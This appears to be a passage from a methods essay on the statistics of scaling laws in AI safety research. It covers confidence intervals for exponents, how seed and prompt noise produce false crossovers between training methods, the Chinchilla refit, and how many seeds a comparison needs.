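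Canale's own measurements show that the exponent becomes less certain when the range of model sizes is narrower. In one experiment, he fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to stop choosing answers that express a wish for power or similar aims. The compute needed to bring the rate of such answers down to 5% grew with an exponent of 0.48 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.60). In an exploratory refit, Canale kept only the four sizes from 7 billion upwards, which span a tenfold range. The exponent was 0.59, and the interval ran from 0.39 to 0.94, more than twice as wide. The formula for single runs predicts an even larger increase, but most sizes had three seeds, which supplied extra degrees of freedom.

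The largest and smallest models have the most influence on the slope, because each point's weight is proportional to its distance from the average x. With five evenly spaced sizes, the middle one has no influence on the slope. Li and colleagues saw a related effect when they fitted pretraining curves to their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Removing the models above about 100 million parameters greatly shifted the predicted best ratio of training data to model size.

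The influence of the end sizes also complicates the bootstrap, a common way to obtain intervals. Researchers resample their runs with replacement, refit the curve, and repeat this many times to see how much the exponent varies. With five sizes and one run each, about a third of resamples omit the largest model. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* used 1,500 resamples for each group and treated its intervals as conservative because resamples without the largest models lose the only constraint on that end of the fit. With three sizes and one run each, the method breaks down because one resample in nine contains only a single size and has no slope.

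### The difference between two exponents

To claim that one method improves faster with scale than another, researchers need an interval for the difference between the two exponents. If the two methods' errors are independent and equally large, the standard error of this difference is √2 times that of one exponent. Pooling both sets of residuals to estimate their standard deviation, σ, doubles the degrees of freedom to 2(m−2), where m is the number of model sizes. Over two decades of model size, the interval's half-width is about 1.9σ with three sizes and 0.95σ with five.

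In the sketch, the exponents of methods A and B differ by 0.1, and the three model sizes span a factor of 100. For a half-width of 0.1, σ can be at most 0.053, which is about 0.6 percentage points at a violation rate of 12%. Sampling alone would produce that much scatter in a test with 2,600 cases, and variation between seeds would add more. Even with σ at 0.053, about four in ten experiments would fail to detect the difference.

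To show that two curves are parallel, researchers have to decide in advance how small a difference they would ignore, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. An interval that merely includes zero is not enough. Canale suggests a margin of 0.1 when comparing an exponent with a fixed value. With the same margin for the difference between two methods, five model sizes spanning a factor of 100 would need a σ below about 0.1, even if the estimated difference were zero.

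### Using a known noise level or a prior

With three or four sizes, much of the confidence interval's width comes from not knowing σ. If researchers know σ from earlier experiments, they can replace the t multiplier with 1.96. For three sizes over one decade, this reduces the half-width from 7.8σ to 1.2σ.

Researchers usually estimate the noise from repeated seeds. Three seeds at each of three sizes give nine runs and six degrees of freedom for this estimate. If σ is now the standard deviation between seeds, the half-width over one decade is 0.87σ, compared with 1.1σ for nine different sizes with one seed each. The repeated design looks slightly better because six of its nine runs are at the ends of the range.

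But its interval covers only variation between seeds. If the true curve bends, or one model in the family had an unusual pretraining run, the results from every seed at that size fall on the same side of the fitted line. Canale therefore recommends resampling whole model sizes as well as seeds and test cases.

A prior is a probability distribution that describes what researchers believe about the exponent before seeing the data. Suppose σ is known to be 0.2 and there are three sizes over one decade, so the standard error is 0.123. The prior is a normal distribution centred on −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each source counts in proportion to one over its variance:

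- weight of the data: 1/0.123² ≈ 66
- weight of the prior: 1/0.1² = 100
- standard deviation of the combined estimate: 1/√(66 + 100) ≈ 0.078

Adding the prior reduces the interval's half-width from 0.24 to 0.15. But the prior has 60% of the weight, so if the data alone gave an exponent of +0.10, the combined estimate would be −0.05. A reader who doubted the prior would have little reason to accept even the sign of that estimate.

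*Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) combines data with a prior in this way to find good training settings, and allows a uniform prior when nothing is known about the coefficients. With a uniform prior and a known σ, the interval matches the ordinary one, so the narrowing comes entirely from the information in the prior.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) uses a more elaborate prior. It trains a neural network on artificial scaling curves and applies it to the first few points of real ones. The paper reports that this estimated uncertainty better than several alternatives. The method works if real curves resemble the artificial ones. Researchers can check this against many published scaling curves for loss, but few for comparisons of safety methods.

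### A gap that grew over three sizes

Kumar and colleagues compared standard DPO with their own method, Staged-Competence, at three model sizes. DPO here trains on pairs of safe and unsafe answers in random order, while Staged-Competence works from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with one seed each instead of the three in their main experiments. On unfamiliar prompts, Staged-Competence reduced the average violation rate by 1.6, 13 and 29 percentage points, respectively. They concluded that the gap "widens monotonically with model size".

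The three sizes span only two thirds of a decade. A least-squares line of the gap against log₁₀N has a slope of about 40 points per decade and passes within 2.5 points of every measurement. The estimated σ is 3.0 points, and the standard error of the slope is 6.4. The 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the slope, from −41 to +122 points per decade, so these three measurements alone do not establish that the gap grows.

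With three model sizes, the order of the gaps adds little evidence. If the gaps differ only by noise, their six possible orders are equally likely, so they rise steadily with size one time in six. With five sizes, the chance would be one in 120.

Kumar and colleagues' other experiments give a separate estimate of the noise. With three seeds on Qwen3-8B, the violation rates on the three tests had standard deviations of 5.3 to 10.3 points for DPO and 3.3 to 4.2 points for Staged-Competence. The gap between the two methods, averaged over the tests, has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points if the tests vary independently across seeds and 8.1 if they rise and fall together. The published figures do not show which case is closer.

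If one of those values held at every size, the interval for the slope would be 40 ± 20 or 40 ± 33, and both exclude zero. But three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and allowing for that widens the intervals to about ±32 and ±54, the wider of which includes zero. The noise may be smaller at other sizes. On two other models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, DPO's violation rates were lower and the standard deviations were mostly below 2.5 points.

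The evidence is therefore better than the interval of ±81 suggests. The gaps at 4 and 8 billion parameters are large compared with any plausible seed noise, and the gap at 8 billion was 24.8 points in the three-seed experiment. The advantage was probably greater at 8 billion parameters than at 1.7 billion. Kumar and colleagues also report that DPO's violation rate rose with model size while their method's stayed roughly constant. If that pattern is real, the gap would still grow with size under any monotone transformation of the violation rate.

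The advantage's rate of growth is much less certain, and so is whether the growth continues. Against jailbreak attacks, the advantage was 5 points at the smallest size and 26 to 27 points at both larger ones. A line fitted to these three values has a slope of 33 points per tenfold increase in model size, with an interval of about ±209 points. Kumar and colleagues describe the advantage as reaching a plateau.

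The claim that Staged-Competence is equally safe at every size is also fragile. In the single-seed series, its violation rate on unfamiliar prompts stayed between 2% and 8%. At 8 billion parameters it was 4.0%, but the three-seed average for the same model and method was 13.3%. The two experiments divided the data differently, leaving less for training in the three-seed runs, so a modest change in setup may have changed the rate by more than the variation between seeds. Kumar and colleagues also started from models with the original safety training removed, and the 8-billion-parameter model came from a different developer than the two smaller ones.

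Adding two more sizes, for five in total over the same two thirds of a decade, would narrow the interval considerably, to about ±18 points per decade if the estimated σ stayed at 3 points. Running three seeds at 1.7 billion parameters would be a useful first step that takes less compute, because the smallest model influences the slope as much as the largest.

### Checks on larger studies

Even pretraining studies that fit hundreds of runs can report the wrong confidence intervals. The best-known case is the 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, who developed the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla and published a widely used scaling formula. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the loss formula introduced earlier, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

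Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). The original data were not public, so they recovered 245 runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each point, which gave the loss to within about 0.01. They left out five outliers and fitted the remaining 240.

| Quantity | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
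| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| Exponent α (model size) | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| Exponent β (training data) | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| β/(α+β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The value in the last row determines how quickly the best model size grows with the compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for it, while Besiroglu and colleagues' 80% interval was about 50 times wider. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 runs (50² × 240).

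An error in the fitting procedure caused the narrow interval. Hoffmann and colleagues' software averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. This made the quantity it was minimising so small that the optimiser stopped before reaching the best fit. The optimiser also stopped early on every bootstrap resample, so the estimates stayed near their starting values and varied little. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed the cause.

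The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the predicted data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The published formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refit gave about 20, consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods and with the ratio they used to train Chinchilla.

Li and colleagues showed how such an error can go undetected in a second analysis. When they started the optimiser at the published values, it returned almost the same values from the recovered data, but a search from thousands of starting points found a better fit. A straight line on logarithmic axes avoids this problem because it has an exact solution, but a curve with a floor has no such solution. Most papers that Li and colleagues surveyed reported no meaningful check of their fitted law.

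Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, asked how close two exponents can be before no method of analysis can tell them apart. He worked on cities and organisms, where rival theories often predict exponents only 0.05 to 0.1 apart. For independent, normally distributed noise, the smallest detectable difference at two standard errors is

2σ/√V

where V is the sum of squared deviations of log size within each city or organism. For one model family, V is the same as Sxx. With five sizes over two decades, the limit is 0.55σ, compared with the half-width of 0.87σ in the table. A known σ removes most of the difference between these figures, but a better estimator cannot go below 0.55σ.

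Kirkley's limit also applies to data from many systems, each with its own constant a. If researchers observe every system at only one size, V is zero and they cannot determine the exponent, because a different constant for each system can compensate for any change in slope. Similarly, a trend across a chart with one model from each of several developers mixes the effect of size with differences in how the developers trained their models.

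US incomes show how large this effect can be. Across 381 metropolitan areas, income scaled with population to the power 1.071 ± 0.018. Within the same areas over time, the exponent was 1.013 ± 0.040, which is compatible with proportionality. Kirkley's result suggests that the first exponent was higher because productive workers had moved to larger cities.

### Checkpoints add points but not independent runs

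Training a model produces intermediate checkpoints, which are saved copies from earlier in the run. Including them in a fit gives dozens of data points from five runs with almost no extra compute. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that this greatly improves fits to pretraining losses, even though a checkpoint from halfway through a long run differs from the final model of a run half as long.

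Li and colleagues found a less consistent benefit from using intermediate checkpoints. They fitted curves to final checkpoints only, to all checkpoints, and to the checkpoints left after discarding the first 10%, 20% or 50% of training. Intermediate checkpoints sometimes made the fits more stable, but not reliably, and the effect depended on other choices in the analysis.

Checkpoints can make the fitted curve's interval far too narrow. An unlucky seed tends to affect a whole stretch of training, so neighbouring checkpoints miss the curve in the same direction. Suppose each of five runs over two decades supplies ten late checkpoints, and the errors of any two from the same run have a correlation of 0.9. Treating all 50 points as independent gives a half-width of 0.17σ. But averaging the ten errors within a run reduces their standard deviation by only 5%, and there are still only five runs,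 so the correct half-width is about 0.83σ, nearly five times as large. In the city data, Kirkley found that treating each area's yearly deviations as independent overstated the precision sixfold.

Researchers can avoid this by averaging the checkpoints within each run before fitting, or by resampling whole runs in the bootstrap. For safety methods, they also have to decide which checkpoints are comparable. A checkpoint from halfway through safety training has had only part of the training, so its violation rate belongs on a separate curve for models with less safety training.

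## Telling a real crossover from seed noise

To judge whether a measured reversal is real, researchers need to know how much a single point can vary by chance and how often that much variation would reverse the ranking of two methods.

### Sources of noise in one point

The noise from using a limited number of test prompts is the simplest to calculate. If a model's true violation rate is p and researchers test it on T independent prompts, the measured rate has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/T). For a rate of 20% on 500 prompts, that is 1.8 percentage points. Halving this error takes four times as many prompts. Very small tests give imprecise rates. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning, measures refusals on ten prompts, where a rate of 50% has a 95% interval from 24% to 76%.

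The same model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, because language models usually pick their words at random from a probability distribution. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging a prompt from a single response misclassified 7.6% of prompts. Answers can still vary when the temperature, which controls this randomness, is set to zero. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged 8-billion-parameter model twice on 200 maths problems at temperature zero. The second run failed nine problems that the first had solved and solved six that the first had failed. Such changes partly cancel in the average, so the score moved by only 1.5 points. In a further test, sending the requests one at a time instead of 64 at once reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

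A new training seed changes the model itself. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares five models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, two complete runs of one configuration differed by eight points in harmfulness before any attack, although part of that difference came from randomness in the responses.

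The size of the seed effect depends on the outcome measured, so a seed standard deviation from one test cannot be used for another. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for three ways of training Qwen3-8B to refuse. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests, but 8.0 points in needless refusals on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones resembling dangerous requests.

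Most safety comparisons start from one pretrained model and vary only the fine-tuning seed, so they miss variation from pretraining. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds each, and gave each the same safety training with two seeds, producing 150 models. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts, the pretraining seed for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%.

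With the dataset fixed, the safety-training seed accounts for 19 of the remaining 51 percentage points of variance. Repeating only the safety training would therefore show about 60% of the full standard deviation between runs (√(19/51) ≈ 0.61). These shares are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 16% to 59% for the pretraining run and 11% to 37% for the safety-training seed.

Scores also vary between checkpoints of a single run, so a reported score depends partly on when training stopped. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, spanned a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints from training a 1-billion-parameter model.

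Finally, graders disagree about what counts as a violation. When two of the researchers in the Chang study labelled the same 1,200 responses as refusals or not, their Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the true violation rate is p, and a grader catches a share s of true violations and wrongly flags a share f of safe answers, the expected measured rate is s·p + f·(1−p). If s and f are the same for both methods, the gap between the methods is multiplied by s − f, but the curves still cross at the same size. If the grader misreads one method's style of answer more often, that method's whole curve shifts, and running more seeds will not correct the shift.

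The variances of independent noise sources add, so a seed standard deviation of 3 points and a sampling error of 1.8 points give a total error of √(3² + 1.8²) ≈ 3.5 points for one run. Testing that model on 2,000 prompts instead of 500 reduces the total only to 3.1. Training four models and testing each on the same 500 prompts reduces the error of their average to at most 2.3. Adding prompts helps most when the test is small, but training is the larger source of noise here, so adding seeds helps more.

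### Results that changed with new seeds

Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose which of three statements about an image was true. They used four training set sizes, so the horizontal axis of their curve is the number of examples, not model size. Their original runs all used one seed and suggested that more data helped up to 2,600 examples. They then repeated every size with three new seeds.

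| Training examples | Error, original seed | Mean error, three new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9% | 3.97% |
| 2,348 | 3.9% | 4.03% |
| 2,600 | 3.5% | 4.07% |
| 3,000 | 4.0% | 4.07% |

The new averages differ by only one test item in 1,000. Yet with the original seed, the improvement from 2,000 to 2,348 examples had a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.0 points. Hoque and Hossain calculated that interval by resampling the test items, so it showed that the two trained models differed, but not that another pair of runs would differ in the same way.

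Their data also show how unreliable a spread estimated from three seeds can be. At 2,000 examples, the new seeds had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, but the original run was 0.93 points above their mean.

Training noise was larger in a fine-tuning study by Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training data and schedules. When they then repeated one configuration with three seeds, it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had written down.

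Kirouane and Petrocheilos described the training variation as roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points for 1,000 test items. Their ratio compares the full range between seeds with a margin of error. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the seed standard deviation of 4.4 points is about 2.5 times as large. That standard deviation is very uncertain because it comes from only three runs, and its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. One recipe effect, of 6.9 points, was still distinguishable from seed noise. It was smaller than the range between seeds, but it was estimated from 15 separately trained models instead of a single run of each recipe.

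In "Phantom Gains", new seeds reversed the order of two methods. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of training a model on its own solutions to maths problems. STaR keeps the solutions that reach the known correct answer, while majority-vote training keeps those that agree with the model's most common answer. They measured how many previously solved problems the model lost for each new one it gained, so lower is better.

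| Seed | STaR | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.74 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.45 | 1.33 |

Majority-vote training looked less destructive in the first seed but more destructive in the other two. Pooling the problems from the two later seeds gave a p-value of 0.0076 for the difference between methods, but Xu and colleagues declined to rely on it. The pooled problems still came from only two training runs. Their separate check of refusals shows the effect of a small test set. With ten prompts, self-training appeared to have reduced refusals by 10 points, but the drop disappeared with 50 prompts.

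### How many seeds a comparison needs

Researchers can calculate the number of seeds before training. To detect a true gap Δ between two methods at one model size, each method needs about

n = 2·((z₁ + z₂)·σ/Δ)²

seeds, where σ is the standard deviation of a method's scores between seeds. For a test at the 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. The second constant, z₂, sets the power, which is the probability of detecting a gap that really exists. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

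With σ = 3 points and a gap of Δ = 5 points, 80% power requires 2·(2.8·3/5)² ≈ 5.6, or six seeds per method, and 90% power requires eight. The required number grows with the square of σ/Δ, so a gap of 2.5 points would take 23 seeds per method at 80% power. Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied the formula to their own effects at 90% power and found that they needed about 11 seeds per method for the largest effect and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, more than they could run in either case.

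The formula treats σ as known. If researchers estimate it from the same runs, they need the larger t multiplier, which raises the requirement from six seeds to seven. With three seeds per method, the chance of detecting the 5-point gap is about one in three. The formula also assumes roughly normal noise, an assumption that fails when the seeds' results fall into two clusters.

Training two methods at five model sizes with six seeds each would take 60 runs. Researchers estimating a slope don't need six seeds at every size, because the fit combines evidence across sizes. Researchers testing a crossover gain most from running extra seeds at the sizes where they claim each method leads.

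### Pairing seeds and prompts

Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce the noise in the gap. If the two scores from each seed have correlation ρ, the gap for that seed has variance 2σ²(1−ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the example above needs about five seeds per method instead of seven. With no correlation, pairing doesn't reduce the variance and leaves fewer degrees of freedom.

Giving two methods the same seed number does not guarantee that their results will be correlated. It helps if the seed gives both the same starting weights and the same order of examples, but if one method changes the training data, the two runs no longer see the same examples in the same order. Starting both methods from the same pretrained model pairs them more dependably, because quirks of that model that affect both equally cancel in the comparison. The result then applies to that pretrained model, and only further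 pretraining runs can show whether it holds for others.

*Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (Zeng and She, 2026) used shared seeds to compare image encoders, which turn camera images into input for a robot-control model. With a 450-million-parameter model, the SigLIP encoder had lower average error than DINOv2 on both sets of tasks. With a different model of 3.3 billion parameters, DINOv2 led on the spatial tasks, although the two encoders were practically tied on one of the three seeds.

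The object tasks with the larger model show why the individual pairs matter. DINOv2 had the lower error with two of the three seeds, but SigLIP won by so much with the third that its average error was slightly lower. A researcher who counted wins would report a crossover between the two models, and one who compared averages would not.

Testing both methods on the same prompts has a more predictable benefit. Suppose models A and B each answer 500 prompts, and A commits 100 violations (20%) while B commits 80 (16%). If the prompts were different, the 4-point gap would have a standard error of 2.4 points and could easily be due to chance. Now suppose the prompts were the same, and both models failed on 70 of them. Then 30 prompts broke only A and 10 broke only B. The remaining 460 prompts say nothing about which model is safer. For shared prompts, the standard error of the gap is

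√(b + c − (b−c)²/T)/T

where b and c are the numbers of prompts that broke only one of the models. Here it is 1.25 points, about half as large. McNemar's test compares b with c directly, and a split of 30 to 10 or worse would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 experiments.

McNemar's test compares two particular trained models, so it doesn't measure how either method would do with another seed. In the "HALDETECT" study, new seeds exposed the mistake of drawing conclusions about the methods from such a comparison.

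### How easily noise makes curves cross

Suppose methods A and B are identical, so that only independent noise separates their scores. At each model size, either is equally likely to come out ahead. With m sizes, the probability that the same method leads at all of them is 2·(1/2)^m, so the order changes at least once with probability

1 − 2^(1−m)

If two methods are equally good and seed noise independently decides which one leads at each model size, the lead will change at least once across three sizes 75% of the time. A single switch, where one method leads at every size up to some point and the other leads at every size after it, is more convincing. Of the 2^m possible patterns across m sizes, 2(m−1) have this form.

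Fitting straight lines does not prevent false crossovers either. Two fitted lines almost always cross somewhere. If the methods are identical, the noise is normal, and the m tested sizes are evenly spaced, the lines cross within the tested range with probability (2/π)·arctan√(3(m−1)/(m+1)).

| Model sizes | Order changes at least once | Single clean switch | Fitted lines cross within tested range |
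|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 56% |
| 4 | 88% | 38% | 59% |
| 5 | 94% | 25% | 61% |
| 8 | 99% | 5% | 63% |

A clean switch is less likely to occur by chance when researchers test more sizes. It is fairly good evidence of a real crossover at eight sizes but almost none at three, where half of all comparisons between identical methods produce one. The probability that fitted lines cross by chance instead rises slightly with more sizes, because the fitted gap between identical methods stays close to zero across the whole range and a small tilt can change its sign.

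A real lead makes a false crossover less likely but does not rule it out. Suppose method A is truly better than method B at every size, by exactly one standard error of the measured gap. A then comes out ahead at any one size with probability 84%, and at all of three sizes with probability 60%. In the other 40% of experiments, B appears to win at one or more sizes. If the seed standard deviation is 3 points and each method has one run per size, one standard error of the gap is 4.2 points, so even a constant 4.2-point lead would often seem to reverse.

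Comparing many methods makes false crossovers even more common. Five identical methods form ten pairs, and with three model sizes, about five of those pairs will show a clean switch on average. A researcher who plots all five curves and then discusses the most interesting crossing has picked it from several that seed noise alone would produce.

### Calculating the crossover size

The crossover in the sketch came from setting two power laws equal. In general, if method A follows y = a_A·N^(k_A) and method B follows y = a_B·N^(k_B), the curves meet at

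N* = (a_B/a_A)^(1/(k_A − k_B))

Suppose A's violation rate is 0.20·N^−0.1 and B's is 0.25·N^−0.2, with N in billions of parameters. At 1 billion parameters, B's rate is 1.25 times A's. The exponents differ by 0.1, so the curves cross at N* = 1.25^10 ≈ 9.3 billion parameters, where both rates are 0.16.

A small error in a slope moves the crossover a long way because the crossover formula raises a number to the power of one over the difference between the exponents. The crossover would be at 1.25^6.7 ≈ 4.4 billion parameters if the true difference were 0.15, and at 1.25^20 ≈ 87 billion if it were 0.05. So an error of up to 0.05 in either direction could put the crossover anywhere in a 20-fold range of model sizes. Even a single exponent estimated from five sizes over two decades has an uncertainty of ±0.087 when σ is 0.1, according to the earlier table of half-widths.

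The crossover size is also more uncertain on the high side. Reducing the difference in exponents by 0.05 multiplies the crossover size by 9.3, but increasing the difference by 0.05 only roughly halves the size. A symmetric interval around 9.3 billion would hide this.

### Intervals that can be infinite

Fieller's method gives a confidence interval for a ratio of two uncertain numbers, such as the logarithm of the crossover size. The fitted gap between log violation rates is γ + δ·x, where x is log₁₀ of model size measured from the middle of the tested range. The curves therefore cross at x = −γ/δ, as in the binomial regression.

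Instead of putting an error bar on this ratio, Fieller's method tests every possible x in turn. It keeps all those at which the gap does not differ significantly from zero, which are the values that satisfy

(γ + δ·x)² ≤ t²·(v_γ + x²·v_δ)

Here v_γ and v_δ are the squared standard errors of the two estimates, and t is the same multiplier as in the half-widths. Measuring x from the middle of the range makes the two errors independent, so the formula has no covariance term.

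Suppose researchers test the two methods in the example at five evenly spaced sizes from 1 to 100 billion parameters, with one run per method at each size, and the fit happens to recover the true curves. The squared standard errors are then 0.4σ² for γ and 0.8σ² for δ, and t is 2.45.

| Residual spread σ | 95% interval for the crossover |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.8 to 22 billion parameters |
| 0.10 | 31 million to 730 billion |
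| 0.12 | every model size |

A σ of 0.10 is not unusually large, since a test with 500 prompts produces about that much sampling error by itself when the violation rate is near 16%. Seed noise would add to that error, while testing both methods on the same prompts would remove some of it. The estimate of 9.3 billion is exactly right in all three cases, but when σ is 0.12 the data cannot rule out any crossover size.

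The interval for the crossover size becomes unbounded when the difference between the slopes is not statistically significant. The data are then compatible with parallel lines, which never meet, so there is no largest plausible size. Sometimes the interval splits into two pieces, such as "below 500 million or above 200 billion". This happens when one method clearly leads in the middle of the range but the data do not show whether its lead is growing or shrinking.

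A common alternative is the bootstrap, which gives a new crossover for each resample. But in some resamples the two slopes are nearly equal, and in others their order is reversed. As the difference between the slopes passes through zero, the calculated crossover jumps from an enormous model size to a tiny one, or the reverse. After the sign changes, the crossover marks the model size at which A overtakes B, instead of B overtaking A.

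Taking the middle 95% of the resampled crossover sizes mixes cases where B overtakes A with cases where A overtakes B, and can give finite limits even when the data allow parallel curves. Discarding the resamples that don't show B overtaking A narrows the interval without justification. It is clearer to report the share of resamples in which B overtakes A within the tested range, the share in which A overtakes B there, and the share with no crossing there.

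### Requiring a clear lead on both sides

Researchers often care less about the exact crossover size than about whether the order reverses at all. A stricter test for a reversal requires the interval for the gap between A and B to lie entirely on A's side of zero at a chosen small size and entirely on B's side at a chosen large size.

In the sketch, with a seed standard deviation of 1 point, A's lead at the smallest size would clearly exceed seed noise, but B's lead at the largest would not. The measurements would support the claim that A's lead shrinks with size, but not that B overtakes A.

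This test rarely produces a false crossover. If the methods are identical, each gap has a 2.5% chance of appearing significant in the required direction, and the chance that both do is about 0.06%. The risk is highest, at 2.5%, when A truly leads in small models and the methods are equal in large ones. These figures assume that the researchers choose both sizes before seeing the results, because searching all pairs for a significant reversal would raise the risk.

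Both comparisons need enough data for the test to succeed. If each method truly leads by 5 points at one of the two sizes, the seed standard deviation is known to be 3 points, and each method has six seeds per size, each comparison succeeds about 82% of the time. Both succeed about 68% of the time. Using eight seeds raises the chance that both succeed to about 84%, but requires 32 training runs. A failed test therefore does not rule out a crossover. If the test succeeds, it shows only that the curves cross somewhere between the two sizes.

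### How often small-scale rankings hold

The largest direct evidence on reversals comes from pretraining. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. These include the models that Chang and colleagues later gave safety training. For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, Magnusson and colleagues checked whether the dataset that gave small models higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests also did so at 1 billion parameters.

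Ranking the datasets with models of 150 million parameters picked the right winner in about 80% of pairs. Not all of the other 20% are real crossovers. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some datasets on most tests. Magnusson and colleagues defined the winner by an average over three seeds, so noise could have made them pick the wrong winner in a close pair. They reported that the measured trends cross often, but that true crossovers are hard to separate from variation in the evaluation.

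None of the eight curve-fitting methods in "DataDecide" chose datasets more accurately than a single-size ranking with the same compute. A fitted curve should have an advantage when the curves later cross, because a single-size ranking is then always wrong. But the default method uses three constants to predict loss from compute and four more to predict accuracy from loss, so its fits can respond to noise as well as to a change of order.

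Even a straight line, which has only two constants, has this problem. If researchers fit one to five sizes spaced evenly over two orders of magnitude and extrapolate it by one more, the prediction has a standard error of 1.34σ, compared with σ for the single measurement at the largest size. If the methods keep their order, as most pairs of datasets did, extrapolation gives a noisier estimate of the same ranking. It helps only when the slopes differ enough to outweigh the extra noise.

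These results concern datasets and general ability in models of at most 1 billion parameters, so they don't show how often safety methods change order. They still provide a useful baseline for forecasts from fitted safety curves, which should at least be more accurate than guessing that the method ahead at the largest tested size will stay ahead.

Heineman and colleagues used the same models to find which tests give rankings that hold. They defined a test's signal as the difference between the best and worst model's scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of scores over the last few checkpoints of a run, with both divided by the average score. Neither predicted much by itself, but the ratio of signal to noise correlated strongly with how often small models ranked the datasets correctly (R = 0.79). A test's usefulness therefore depends on how much the options' scores differ compared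 with its noise.

Measuring checkpoint noise takes no extra training. To see whether it could replace seed noise, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models of 1 billion parameters with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Tests with more checkpoint noise also had more noise from both sources (R² of 0.82 and 0.86), so researchers can use checkpoints to identify the noisier tests. But the checkpoint and seed standard deviations may still differ, so researchers still need repeated training runs for the seed formula.

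Averaging scores over the last checkpoints also helped a little. It raised the share of correct decisions on a 30-test average from 68.9% to 71.3% when 60-million-parameter models were used to predict the ranking at 1 billion parameters.

### Reversals with independent support

In an early case from safety research, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that safety training with RLHF lowered smaller models' performance on a wide range of tests of other abilities, a loss known as an alignment tax. Models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF when the prompt contained no worked examples, and performed as well as before when it contained some.

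The curves with and without RLHF cross below 13 billion parameters on the first kind of test, but on the second they meet without a clear reversal. RLHF severely hurt small models and helped models at two larger sizes, which is more convincing evidence of a crossover than a narrow lead at the largest size alone. The result concerns general ability and does not show that RLHF prevents more violations in larger models.

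The most thorough comparison of full curves uses models that match images with text. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* compares CLIP, which learns to match each image to its caption, with MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions. It covers 15 model configurations and 11 amounts of training data, with one run per combination in the main series. At each level of compute, the researchers kept the runs with the lowest error and fitted a power law with a floor and an added constant for very small runs.

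CLIP had lower error than MaMMUT in small runs but higher error in large ones. For image recognition and retrieval, the fitted curves crossed between about 10^19 and 10^20 arithmetic operations on three training datasets and with two learning-rate schedules. For dividing an image into labelled regions, they crossed at about 10^18 operations, so the amount of compute at which MaMMUT overtakes CLIP depends on the task.

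The study had only one run per combination, so seed noise cannot be measured directly. But each dataset required new training runs, and the crossover appeared on all three, in the same direction and within the same tenfold range. Noise could easily produce one crossover, but it would be unlikely to produce three that match this closely. The agreement between recognition and retrieval is weaker evidence against noise, because both tests used the same trained models.

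For larger CLIP and MaMMUT models trained on 12.8 billion image-text samples, the curves predicted accuracies of 79.6% and 82.0%. The measured accuracies were 79.2% and 80.3%. MaMMUT was ahead, as predicted, but by 1.1 points instead of 2.4, and its accuracy fell below the predicted 95% interval of 81.5% to 82.6%.

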